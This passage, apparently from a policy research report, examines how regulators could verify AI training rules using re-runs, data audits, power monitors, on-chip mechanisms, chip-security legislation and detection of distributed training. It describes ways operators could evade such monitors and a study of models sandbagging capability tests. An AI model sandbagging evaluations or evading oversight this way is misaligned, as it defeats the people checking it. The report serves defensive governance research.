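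For the research run, though, the worry is that the operator trained on prohibited documents it didn't declare. This test wouldn't find them, because a verifier can't test a model's memory of a document the verifier has never seen. The verifier would have to re-run the segment of training that used the document.

Some fine-tuning runs are small enough for the verifier to repeat in full. At $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, repeating all ten days of the hospital run would cost $23,000 to $46,000. The verifier could reasonably spend that on a few suspicious runs, but not on every run.

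RL is harder to check this way. Baker and colleagues note that an important defence against false records, putting the training data in a verifiably random order, doesn't work when the model generates its own data during training. The asynchronous runs described above would probably be even harder to check, because the weights can change during an attempt and the verifier would have to reproduce the timing.

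### Checking the starting model and the data

A matching re-run proves little if the verifier knows nothing about the starting model. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) raises this problem for pretraining, where an operator could train on undisclosed data before beginning the declared run. It proposes a statistical test that the starting weights are random. This test can't work for fine-tuning, which starts from a trained model.

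The verifier can instead compare the hash of the starting weights with that of a known model. This is easy for the hospital run, because anyone can download the open-weight model and calculate its hash. The research company's model has no public version, so the company would also have to produce transcripts of the earlier RL and any training before it, back to a model the verifier recognises. These transcripts would also give the cumulative amount of post-training. If an earlier owner kept no checkpoints, nobody can reconstruct the full set of transcripts.

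Then somebody has to look at the data. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to do this:

- Compare how often different words and symbols appear with what the declared kind of data should contain.
- Trace a random sample to its source, for example by asking the hospital whether it supplied those records.
- Measure how well a trusted model predicts the data, since unusual material should be harder to predict.
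- Have a capable AI model read the data and look for anything prohibited.

As with re-running, random sampling can miss a small number of prohibited records. If 1,000 of 10 million records are prohibited, which is as many examples as s1 used, a verifier who reads 10,000 at random has a 63% chance of finding at least one. An AI model could read all the records instead. For a model with 32 billion parameters, reading the data once would take at most a third as much computation as the training run. The model could still misjudge some records. For example, a problem about making programs faster might be ordinary software engineering or AI research.

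Baker and colleagues don't intend their methods for runs this small. They consider rules on runs that use thousands of chips for several months. Each of the example runs uses about a hundredth of the chip-days that a thousand chips would use in two months. They say that checking small amounts of computation would require more precise methods and intrude more on ordinary computing.

### Who gets to see the records

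Hospital records are private, so the honest company may have the better reason to refuse an inspection. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) explains that the operator can use hashes to commit to all of its data but disclose only the batches that the verifier later chooses. This helps somewhat, but in the hospital run the operator would still have to disclose about 5% of the training text and complete copies of the model. Choi and colleagues assume that the operator can trust the verifier with this information.

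The re-run could take place in a facility that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues describe a small cluster whose chips the verifier supplies and guards. The operator provides the files and controls everything that leaves the room, which is little more than a verdict. Harack and colleagues would put such a facility in a neutral country, let both sides inspect it, and perhaps allow either side to wipe the facility's memory in an emergency. They think construction could start immediately, but some of the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. Scher and Thiergart, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

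Confidential Computing, a security feature already in some AI chips, could make it unnecessary to move the files to a new building. Both sides supply encrypted data, and only a program they have approved in advance can read it. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break the current versions.

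The verifier also has reason to keep its tests secret, because an operator that sees them in advance can prepare for them. But secret tests could be a form of spying. In an example from Harack and colleagues, a verifier tests whether a military model recognises a particular camouflage pattern, which would reveal a weakness in the other country's defences. They suggest that neutral states could examine the tests, but don't claim to have solved the problem. Overall, they judge that states can't verify rules on data centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

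### When training is part of the normal work

Re-running checks only the declared run, but the operator may also have used its chips for undeclared work. Even with the β of 0.059 that Kimpson, Baker and Graham reached for energy records, a site with 10,000 H100s could do about 70 undeclared runs a month, each the size of the research run. The verifier would therefore also want to watch the chips' power use for unexpected patterns.

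Kimpson's single-chip monitor learns what normal work looks like from recordings of permitted work, and it detected every training episode hidden within permitted inference. But it depends on those recordings containing no training. When training made up 7% of them, the monitor flagged none of a separate full fine-tuning run. It didn't raise more alarms on permitted work either, so the verifier would have had no warning that the recordings were contaminated.

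Kimpson did not test a site with permission to fine-tune, but the result suggests that the monitor would be little use there. If the recordings left out fine-tuning, every permitted fine-tuning run would set off the alarm. If they included it, the monitor would probably pass the research run as readily as the hospital run. It might still flag a run with a different model size or batch size, because those change the rhythm of the chip's power draw, but the two example runs don't differ in either.

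Testing the monitor on known training is sensible but can give false reassurance. In another of Kimpson's experiments, about 90 seconds of training got into the half-hour of recordings used to set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one hidden run completely but still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it on ordinary training would have concluded that it was working.

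### Three policies for the same two runs

The simplest policy is to license most sites for inference only. Neither company could use such a site for its run, so the verifier wouldn't have to tell the runs apart, and the verifier's recordings of permitted work would contain no training. The hospital company would have to do its run elsewhere, which is a real inconvenience, but not a very large one if other sites are available.

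A more serious problem is that a site can contribute to a prohibited run without training anything, by generating rollouts for RL or text for a student model. To detect the rollouts, the licence could name the exact weights the site may run and require a declaration whenever they change. A run like Composer 2's, with new weights every few minutes, would then be easy to notice. The rule wouldn't help with distillation, because the teacher's weights stay the same, so the verifier would have to find out who receives the text.

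Physical limits on an inference site would do more to stop large runs than small ones. Scher and Thiergart suggest in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that chips could be grouped in sets of, for example, 128, with fast connections within each group and only slow ones to the outside. This would hinder a large pretraining run. But 128 H100s at 40% utilisation could reach MIRI's post-training limit in 23 days, and each of the example runs fits on half a group. Chips that can only do inference would be better, but MIRI doubts that today's specialised inference chips would stop a determined state from training on them.

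A second policy is to license particular sites for declared fine-tuning. Harack and colleagues describe a version called greenlighting, in which the operator submits its training plan to a secure facility and receives a licence that unlocks the chips for that plan alone. The hospital run would get a licence. The research run would be refused one if the company described it honestly, but the company might submit a plan like the hospital's and train on something else. The power readings wouldn't reveal this, so the verifier would have to rely on the re-runs and the data checks. That is a good reason to license only a few sites. The verifier could then repeat a larger share of their runs, and could still treat any training that power monitors detect at other sites as suspicious.

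But fine-tuning needs so little computation that a company could do it outside the licensed sites. Harack and colleagues say it is "nearly impossible to fully govern" once a model's weights have spread widely. They add that governing some of the hardware could still be useful, and that developers could keep the weights of selected models in a few secure places. Both points seem right, but these measures would protect only models that nobody has released yet. The research company in the example started from an open-weight model, and licensing cannot remove the copies people already have.

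A third policy is to test what the finished models can do, regardless of how the companies trained them. The verifier could give each model a set of AI research tasks before and after fine-tuning. This gets closest to the purpose of the rule, and it would treat a coding assistant that accidentally became an excellent AI researcher the same as a model designed to be one. But MIRI says that AI capabilities are still growing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The test also comes only after the training, which is why MIRI's agreement limits computation instead.

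The model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team fine-tuned five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify which ones did. Testing the models from outside failed because the sandbagging models imitated weaker ones too well. Detectors that read a model's internal activity aren't reliable yet either. They vary from model to model and generalise poorly between kinds of deception, according to the review of earlier work in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026).

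A little more training did work in the auditing game. Training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance every time. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

That matters less when the question is what fine-tuning added. The verifier could give the starting model the same extra training and compare the two scores. This should cancel out much of the effect, though nobody seems to have tested it on a pair like the one here. Harack and colleagues warn that the method would fail if developers learned to make models that resist further training.

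The verifier also can't test a model that the operator keeps back, so it would have to confirm that the model it tests has the same hash as the last checkpoint in the transcript. Capability tests therefore work better as a supplement to declarations than as a replacement. If the hospital model were much better at AI research than the model it started from, the verifier would have a good reason to re-run all 240 hours.

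## Chips that report or restrict their own use

Most checks on a declared run use evidence from the operator's own machines, and an operator who wants to cheat can change anything that software controls. A hardware-enabled mechanism is harder to change. It is a function built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts its use and resists tampering. Designers mostly have frontier pretraining in mind, so it is worth trying each mechanism on four different jobs:

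- A frontier pretraining run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which takes 100,000 H100s about 146 days.
- A large RL run like Composer 2's, with weight updates at one site and rollouts at several others.
- A LoRA run that takes a day on one server with eight H100s.
- The same kind of server running a chatbot.

### Readings the operator can't forge

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier relies on counters that a chip reports through software. A cloud company can use it on customers today, because a customer who rents chips doesn't control the software that reads the counters. An operator who owns the chips does. For that case, Rahman and Tajdari set three conditions:

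1. The monitoring program must read the counters by a route the operator can't alter, such as a protected part of the chip's firmware.
2. The chip must sign the readings with a key held in the hardware, so that the operator can't substitute readings from permitted work. Each signature also covers a fresh random number, which prevents the operator from sending an old recording.
3. The chip must check the monitoring program before running it, so that the operator can't install a version that labels everything as inference.

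Some of the features a chip would need to report or restrict its own use already exist. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, NVIDIA fuses secret keys into each H100 during manufacture, and the chip accepts only signed firmware and can produce signed reports about its own state. But NVIDIA designed these features to protect cloud customers from each other, so they don't protect the chip from an owner who opens it up.

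If all three conditions held, a verifier could trust the readings, but the classifier would still have the same blind spots. The chips generating rollouts for the RL run would correctly report inference, and disguised LoRA would still be hard to detect. Rahman and Tajdari cite *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), for a further defence, which is to take readings from the chip, the cluster and the building so that the operator has to falsify all three sets of readings. That helps with large runs, but a LoRA run on one server barely affects the readings for a cluster or a building.

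### Counting operations directly

Energy records can't be used to distinguish a few operations that each use a lot of energy from many that each use little. A trustworthy count of operations would avoid this problem and would also replace the range of 1.8–7.1 × 10²² FLOP for DeepSeek's R1-Zero with a single number.

The cheapest way to measure a chip's use is to reuse the performance counters already in H100s, which track operations and memory traffic. However, NVIDIA made them for debugging and firmware can access them, so they offer little protection against a dishonest operator. Another design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says 40,000 transistors per block would probably not be enough once engineers add defences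 against physical attacks.

Such a count would make the pretraining run obvious, but not the LoRA run. At 40% utilisation, the LoRA run uses about 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, while a month of chatbot service on the same server at 10% utilisation uses about 2 × 10²¹, more than seven times as much. A verifier can use the count to clear a site whose total is below the limit, but at a busy site the verifier also needs to know how much of the total went into each model.

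### Location checks and expiring licences

A location check uses the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed answer. If the answer takes time t, the distance to the chip is at most

$$d \le \frac{ct}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light. An answer within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip, or at least its key, is within 1,500 kilometres. Answers to several servers narrow the area. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The main weakness is the key, because anyone who extracts it from the chip can answer from somewhere else.

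Location data could support a policy that permits fine-tuning only at licensed sites, by confirming that the chips registered to those sites are there and that the others aren't. It can't be used to determine what a chip is doing.

A licence lets the regulator control a chip's use as well as gather information about it. In one design, each security block holds an allowance that falls as the chip works. To renew the allowance, the block generates a random number, the regulator signs a licence containing that number, and the block checks the signature. If the licence expires, the chip stops or slows down. One scheme would slow the chip to 1% of its normal speed.

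Slowing the chips to 1% speed would stretch the pretraining run to 40 years, but the 26-minute s1 run would still finish in 43 hours. Stopping the chips completely would prevent both runs, but it would also stop the chatbot. A licence measured in operations can't separate LoRA from inference either, because an allowance large enough for a month of chatbot service would cover seven of the one-day LoRA runs. To tell them apart, the regulator would have to approve particular programs, and the chip would have to check that it was running them.

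### Slower links between groups of chips

Link limits exploit the difference between the data that training and inference send between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart work through an example in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, using Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. During pretraining, each group of 128 H100s processes its share of a batch in about 6.2 seconds, then sends out a gradient for every parameter and receives the average from all the groups. At two bytes per gradient, this requires

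$$\frac{405 \times 10^{9} \times 2\ \text{bytes}}{6.2\ \text{seconds}} \approx 131\ \text{GB per second in each direction}$$

During inference, only text has to enter and leave the group. Reading 40,000 tokens a second at 17 bits per token requires 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less.

Developers can train with much less communication than this. Scher and Thiergart allow for a 10,000-fold reduction, which leaves about 13 megabytes a second. They suggest a cap of 125 kilobytes a second (1 megabit), which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. They call the figure illustrative because it ignores future improvements in training methods. A cap set too high would not slow these runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions an earlier American idea of 1 gigabyte a second, about 75 times what Scher and Thiergart think a low-communication run would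 need.

The LoRA run stays inside one server, so a cap on links between groups has no effect on it. Even if it used several groups, it would have little to send. At the suggested cap, sending a full set of gradients for an 8-billion-parameter model (16 gigabytes) would take 36 hours, while sending the gradients for rank-1 LoRA on the same model (about 6 megabytes) would take 48 seconds.

RL is between these extremes. Composer 2's distant clusters received roughly five gigabytes of weight changes about every ten minutes, and each transfer would take 11 hours at the cap. An RL run that fitted inside one group would avoid this delay. R1-Zero's 100,000 chip-hours would take 128 chips only 33 days. A set of 128 H100s has slightly too little memory to train a model of that size in the usual way, but newer chips have more memory.

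Chatbots also need some fast connections, because loading Llama 3.1 at the suggested cap would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart would therefore let operators switch to fast links occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Each group also needs enough chips to hold very large models. Llama 3.1 takes up 810 gigabytes in 16-bit format, more than the 640 gigabytes of memory in a server with eight H100s.

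Small groups slow chips down even when the model fits. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win* (2026) cites a measurement by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, in which Nvidia's B200 served DeepSeek-R1 at 941 tokens a second per chip in an eight-chip server and 4,130 in a rack of 72 connected chips. Groups of 128 would leave such a rack intact. Cutting groups to eight to restrict smaller training runs would lose most of that speed, and the LoRA run would still fit in a group.

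### Slowing one kind of work

A chip could also slow some workloads more than others. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, describe controls that limit parts of a chip's memory system while it runs. They simulated an A100 running inference with different limits. Cutting one dimension of its main cache (fast memory shared across the chip) to an eighth slowed prompt reading by 80% but hardly affected the writing of answers. Increasing the cache's response time eightfold slowed the writing of answers but hardly affected prompt reading.

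They aim to restrain an AI system that is behaving dangerously, and they did not test training. Training processes many tokens at once, as prompt reading does, so a smaller cache would probably slow it too. But the chatbot would also take longer to read prompts. An 80% cut in speed makes a job take five times as long, so the pretraining run would take two years instead of five months, and the LoRA run would take five days instead of one.

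Rahman and Tajdari suggest connecting hardware like this to a classifier, so that the chip automatically restricts work that breaks the rules. Each false alarm could then slow down a customer's permitted job.

### A guarantee processor

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general mechanism called FlexHEG. Each AI chip, or a group of them, would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip called a guarantee processor. Data and instructions would pass through this processor, which could inspect them, sign records of the work and optionally enforce rules. Breaking into the enclosure would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the AI chip.

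Chips that report their own use are the only mechanism here that might distinguish the hospital's fine-tuning run from the prohibited research run. The guarantee processor could record hashes of the starting weights and training data, count the operations and sign the record. If every earlier run had such a record, the verifier could add up all the post-training a model had received. The processor could also support a claim that a chip did no training by accounting for all the chip's operations. But somebody would still have to examine the data to decide whether the rules allowed the run.

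FlexHEG is still a design, which Al Ramiah and colleagues' *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls conceptual. The paper recommends developing licences and link limits in parallel. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to have weaker security and simpler rules. Nobody has published how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

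| Mechanism | Frontier pretraining | Large RL run | LoRA on one server | Ordinary inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed telemetry | Detects training | Labels rollouts as inference; untested on the training chips | Can miss disguised runs | Some false alarms |
| Operation count | Far above any proposed limit | Gives the total, including rollouts | Too small to stand out | Can exceed the LoRA run |
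| Location check | Shows the site | Shows each site | Shows the site | Shows the site |
| Expiring licence | Can stop it | Can stop it | Can stop it, along with other work | Stops if the licence expires |
| Link limits, groups of 128 | About 100 times slower | Much slower if it spans groups | No effect | Little effect |
| Memory limits | Probably slower | Probably slower | Probably delays it by days | Slows reading or writing |
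| Guarantee processor | Could check model, data and operations | Could check model, data and operations | Could check model, data and operations | Could confirm the declared model |

### What companies and Congress are doing

Companies and lawmakers have focused on chips' location because they want to stop smuggling. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia representatives told Congressman Bill Foster that the company could build the tracking that the proposed Chip Security Act calls for, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review report. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called such requirements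 "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has not publicly confirmed Foster's account.

Legislators introduced the Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, lawmakers planned to add it to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news report republished by Senator Banks's office. The matter was still undecided on 3 December, when Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relayed that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled support for a group of bills restricting chip sales to China.

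The House committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require security mechanisms on exported chips. These could be location signals or audits at the buyer's site. Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the text calls for "periodic" audits and doesn't require surprise visits. An operator could prepare for the audits if they came at regular intervals.

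Neither location signals nor such audits would reveal a fine-tuning run. The Senate bill comes closer. PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act* says the bill would require a one-year study of other measures, including workload verification. The department could then require some of them within two more years. The House version covers only chips that are exported or already abroad, so it wouldn't apply to American sites such as Colossus 2. Foster plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate advanced chips.

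### How close the other mechanisms are

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms in April 2026. It classes software location checks and external limits on links as near-term projects. On-chip counting, hardware-enforced licences and FlexHEG still need research and development, and counting had no working prototype. Link limits built into the chip are speculative, as is a system in which several governments must jointly approve a run.

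The paper cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough new chips to come into use. If the companies started now, enough of these chips would be in use sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The paper warns that this may be too late, because governments can demand such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips.

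The ratings are one author's judgement, and some of the evidence has changed. The April paper found no systematic tests of workload classifiers against deliberate disguise, but several studies have since tested this. In September, Ansari applied the same scale to a separate set of 20 mechanisms for governing inference and asked a second person to rate seven of them independently. The two raters agreed on five and differed by one step on the other two.

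The September ratings are more favourable because many of the mechanisms use tools that cloud companies already run. Ansari notes that fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model but leave the platform's controls in place. The EU's compute threshold imposes no duties on inference, and neither did the revoked American one. If training and inference become too similar to tell apart, a risk raised in the April paper, mechanisms that depend on the difference will become less effective. Operation counts and guarantee processors would be less affected, provided the rules specified which inference to count.

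### Objections, and the chips already in use

Any feature that lets an outsider control or query a chip could also help an attacker. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* makes this objection to location checks. The objection is stronger for licences, because a location check doesn't need the ability to switch the chip off. Someone who stole the signing keys for licences or found a flaw could shut down everyone's chips, including those used by hospitals and banks. Open designs would let outsiders look for flaws.

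Privacy depends on what the chip reports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says location checks protect privacy without enabling government surveillance. Signed telemetry reveals more about the work but contains no weights or training data. A guarantee processor could inspect both, so its owner would have to trust its encryption and the rules about what leaves the enclosure.

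Countries that import chips may also refuse to let an American regulator switch them off. Requiring consent from several governments would help, but no one has worked out the details. Petrie and colleagues think fully automatic enforcement is probably infeasible, partly because countries would see it as violating their sovereignty.

Even a state can't easily defeat well-secured chips in large numbers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that a specialised laboratory could open and alter individual chips, but that doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive. Tampering would also leave evidence that inspectors might find. These obstacles offer much more reassurance about a pretraining run on 100,000 chips than about a LoRA run on eight.

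The world already has over 20 million AI chips, and any new features would have to be added to them. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version of FlexHEG in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Link limits need only new networking equipment, inspections and cameras, but an operator that left the agreement could remove them just as easily. Retrofitting is realistic at a few large sites but not for every eight-chip server in the world, because finding them all is unrealistic.

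Meanwhile, publicly funded computing centres could publish telemetry from their own chips, labelled by what each job was doing. One candidate is Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has over 10,000 Nvidia chips and trained the open Apertus model. The chips' existing counters are enough for this, and a public centre has little reason to falsify the readings. The recordings would cover only operators whom nobody suspects, and governments might treat voluntary reporting as a substitute for verification. But the recordings could include large RL runs and busy inference servers, which the published classifiers haven't been tested on.

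## Runs spread over small or unregistered clusters

A power probe, a building's meter or a guarantee processor covers only the chips it is attached to. These devices don't cover clusters too small to require registration under an agreement, which anyone could legally keep. They also don't cover chips that should be registered but aren't because the owner hid them or nobody found them.

### What fits below the registration line

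MIRI's agreement would require registration of any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The other two proposals use thresholds based on computing speed, equivalent to about 100 H100s for Miotti and colleagues and about 1,000 for Aguirre. The table shows how much computation the largest unregistered cluster could do under each proposal, at 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic.

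| Proposal | Largest unregistered cluster | One week | 30 days | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 16 H100s | 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.6 × 10²² | 2.0 × 10²³ |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | 1.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP, assuming a speed they call realistic but optimistic. Under the table's assumptions, the same chips would take 18 days to reach that threshold and six months to reach the post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP.

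An operator could do more by running for longer, but at present it doesn't pay to wait long, because a competitor who starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will finish first. If those three improve at continuous annual rates g_H, g_S and g_I, the longest run worth doing is

$$T = \frac{1}{g_H + g_S + g_I}$$

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) puts this at about four and a half months today, but about two years under an agreement that slowed progress. Such an agreement would therefore make slow runs on small clusters more attractive, but it would also give inspectors more time to find them.

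### Dividing a run among distant clusters

An operator could also use many small clusters together. In ordinary pretraining, the clusters would have to exchange gradients after every batch. For a model with 671 billion parameters, the gradients take up 1.3 terabytes at two bytes each. Sending them at 60 megabits per second, a typical home upload speed, would take two days. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that a whole run like DeepSeek-V3's would take 5,000 years this way.

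Newer methods exchange much less. Each cluster trains its own copy for many steps, and only then do the clusters combine their results. If θ is the model they all started from and θ_r is the copy that cluster r ends up with, the next shared model is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \frac{\alpha}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}(\theta - \theta_r)$$

where R is the number of clusters. With α = 1, this is just the average of the copies. The clusters can also compress the changes before sending them. The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the training. In Rahman's model, this drift is usually the largest loss. Depending on the number of copies and the size of the model, it leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation useful.

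RL rollouts are easier to split across clusters because the clusters generating them never need to exchange results with each other, and asynchronous RL can use rollouts that arrive late.

| Work divided among sites | What each site exchanges | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | A gradient for every parameter | After every batch, often within seconds |
| Low-communication pretraining (Covenant-72B) | About 2 GB of compressed changes sent, and the other sites' changes received | About every 21 minutes |
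| Generating rollouts (Composer 2) | About 5 GB of weight changes received, and text sent back | Every 5 to 15 minutes |

The last two rows are surprisingly similar, so memory is now a bigger difference than traffic. Full training needs about eight times as much memory as generating rollouts, so a small cluster can contribute rollouts from a model it couldn't train.

### The largest runs so far

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two ways of spreading out a run. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates chips at several sites, as Cursor did for Composer 2. In decentralised training, many independent contributors provide the chips and no central organisation controls the run. Decentralised projects publish much more about their methods, so they provide most of the evidence.

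*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest documented decentralised pretraining run. Up to 20 contributors at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained a model over the internet. The table compares this run with two earlier ones. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B |
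|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion |
| Training text | 1 trillion tokens | 1.2 trillion tokens | 1.1 trillion tokens |
| Computation | 6 × 10²² FLOP | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Share of time spent computing | 82.1% | Not reported | 94.5% |
| MMLU score | 32.7% | 24.2% | 67.1% |

Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents Consilience, which scored poorly, mainly as proof that such training works at scale. Covenant-72B did better than Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which scored 65.6% after ordinary training on nearly twice as much text. But LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and better data could explain the result. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) says that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned in 2026. The largest known frontier run used about a thousand times as much computation as Covenant-72B.

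The 94.5% figure also makes the run look more efficient than it was. In each 20-minute round, a contributor trained on about 11.8 million tokens, which takes 5.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Eight B200s running at their 16-bit peak could do about four times that in the same time. The chips were busy nearly all the time, but they ran at about 24% of that peak, compared with 40% for a well-run job in one data centre.

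Each contributor to Covenant-72B used eight B200s, equivalent to about 18 H100s, so every contributor would have had to register under MIRI's threshold. The run therefore doesn't show that anyone can train such a model on clusters below that threshold.

*INTELLECT-2* (2025), the best-known example of decentralised RL, describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on chips that anyone could contribute, and calls itself the first large-scale experiment of its kind. Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which the model seemed to do slightly worse than the one it started from, though the cause may be a general problem with RL experiments rather than the decentralised training. Cursor's run is stronger evidence that RL can be spread over several sites, but its weight updates all took place on one large cluster.

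Large companies are also interested in these methods. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents work by Google's AI laboratories on a version that, according to Rahman, keeps running when some of the hardware fails.

### A limit on memory

MIRI's agreement already prohibited people from networking small clusters together for a banned run, but its registration threshold was based only on computing speed. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster below the threshold could have over three times the memory of 16 H100s and train a much larger model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a rule that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s, must also register.

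MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many clusters. Rahman's full report, published a month later, also estimates five times as many clusters but puts the extra cost at roughly 50% for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even without the memory limit, spreading such a run over small clusters would cost about three times as much as doing it in one place.

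All these figures come from a simulation. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. It seems fairly safe to conclude that spread-out runs can exceed MIRI's limits, since Covenant-72B used about half of 10²⁴ FLOP. The costs at larger scales are much less certain.

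The memory limit restricts post-training less than pretraining. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes is enough to fully fine-tune a model with about 80 billion parameters. LoRA needs little more memory than inference, so a cluster within the limit could use it to fine-tune a model several times that size.

### Finding chips that aren't registered

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: controlling the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the permitted cluster size falls. A cluster of 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container. Its cooling looks like the packaged air conditioning on 43% of American commercial buildings, and its 100-kilowatt power demand is ordinary for a mid-sized business. Satellites and electricity records are no use at this size, so verifiers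 have to rely on chip records and people.

Tracking new chips is the most promising method because so few companies make them. TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory, and one makes the most advanced lithography machines. If tracking works from the start of an agreement, inspectors have to search for hidden chips only once, because no new ones can go missing.

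Scher and colleagues would give countries 120 days to find their existing clusters, move them into declared facilities and list every chip, with serial numbers where available. Countries would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so nobody could keep chips they had reported as scrapped. But the register would cover only clusters above the threshold, and for loose chips below it, countries would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

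Whistleblowers are a greater threat to a spread-out run than to a single data centre because more people have to install and maintain the equipment. MIRI assumes that a secret network would need tens of thousands of clusters, while Rahman writes of hundreds or thousands, which would still involve many people. If each insider had an independent 1% chance of reporting the run, a project with 500 insiders would have a 99% chance of exposure. A fine-tuning run on one cluster might involve five insiders, which would give it a 5% chance.

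According to Rahman, the US Senate has passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay people who report violations of chip export rules. The paper proposes a similar programme for prohibited training.

Inspectors can also visit suspicious sites at short notice. Finding one cluster may expose others, since it has to communicate with the rest of its network. Random visits would achieve little, though. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide above 0.1 megawatts. If there were 20,000 and inspectors picked 18 at random each year, the number that an American–Russian nuclear treaty allowed, they would have a 9% chance of visiting at least one site in a network of 100. With five times as many sites in the network, the chance would be 37%, so the memory limit could help. For a run at one site, it would be 0.1%. Clusters of 16 H100s are too small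 to be included in the estimate, so the real odds are worse, and inspectors need a lead from an insider, sales records or a bank.

Rahman rates these methods as follows:

| Method | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Memory limit | Medium | Medium | Low |
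| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Monitoring internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement about distributed pretraining. Most would be lower for a small post-training run, because they depend on the operator needing many chips, sites or people.

### One run divided among cloud providers

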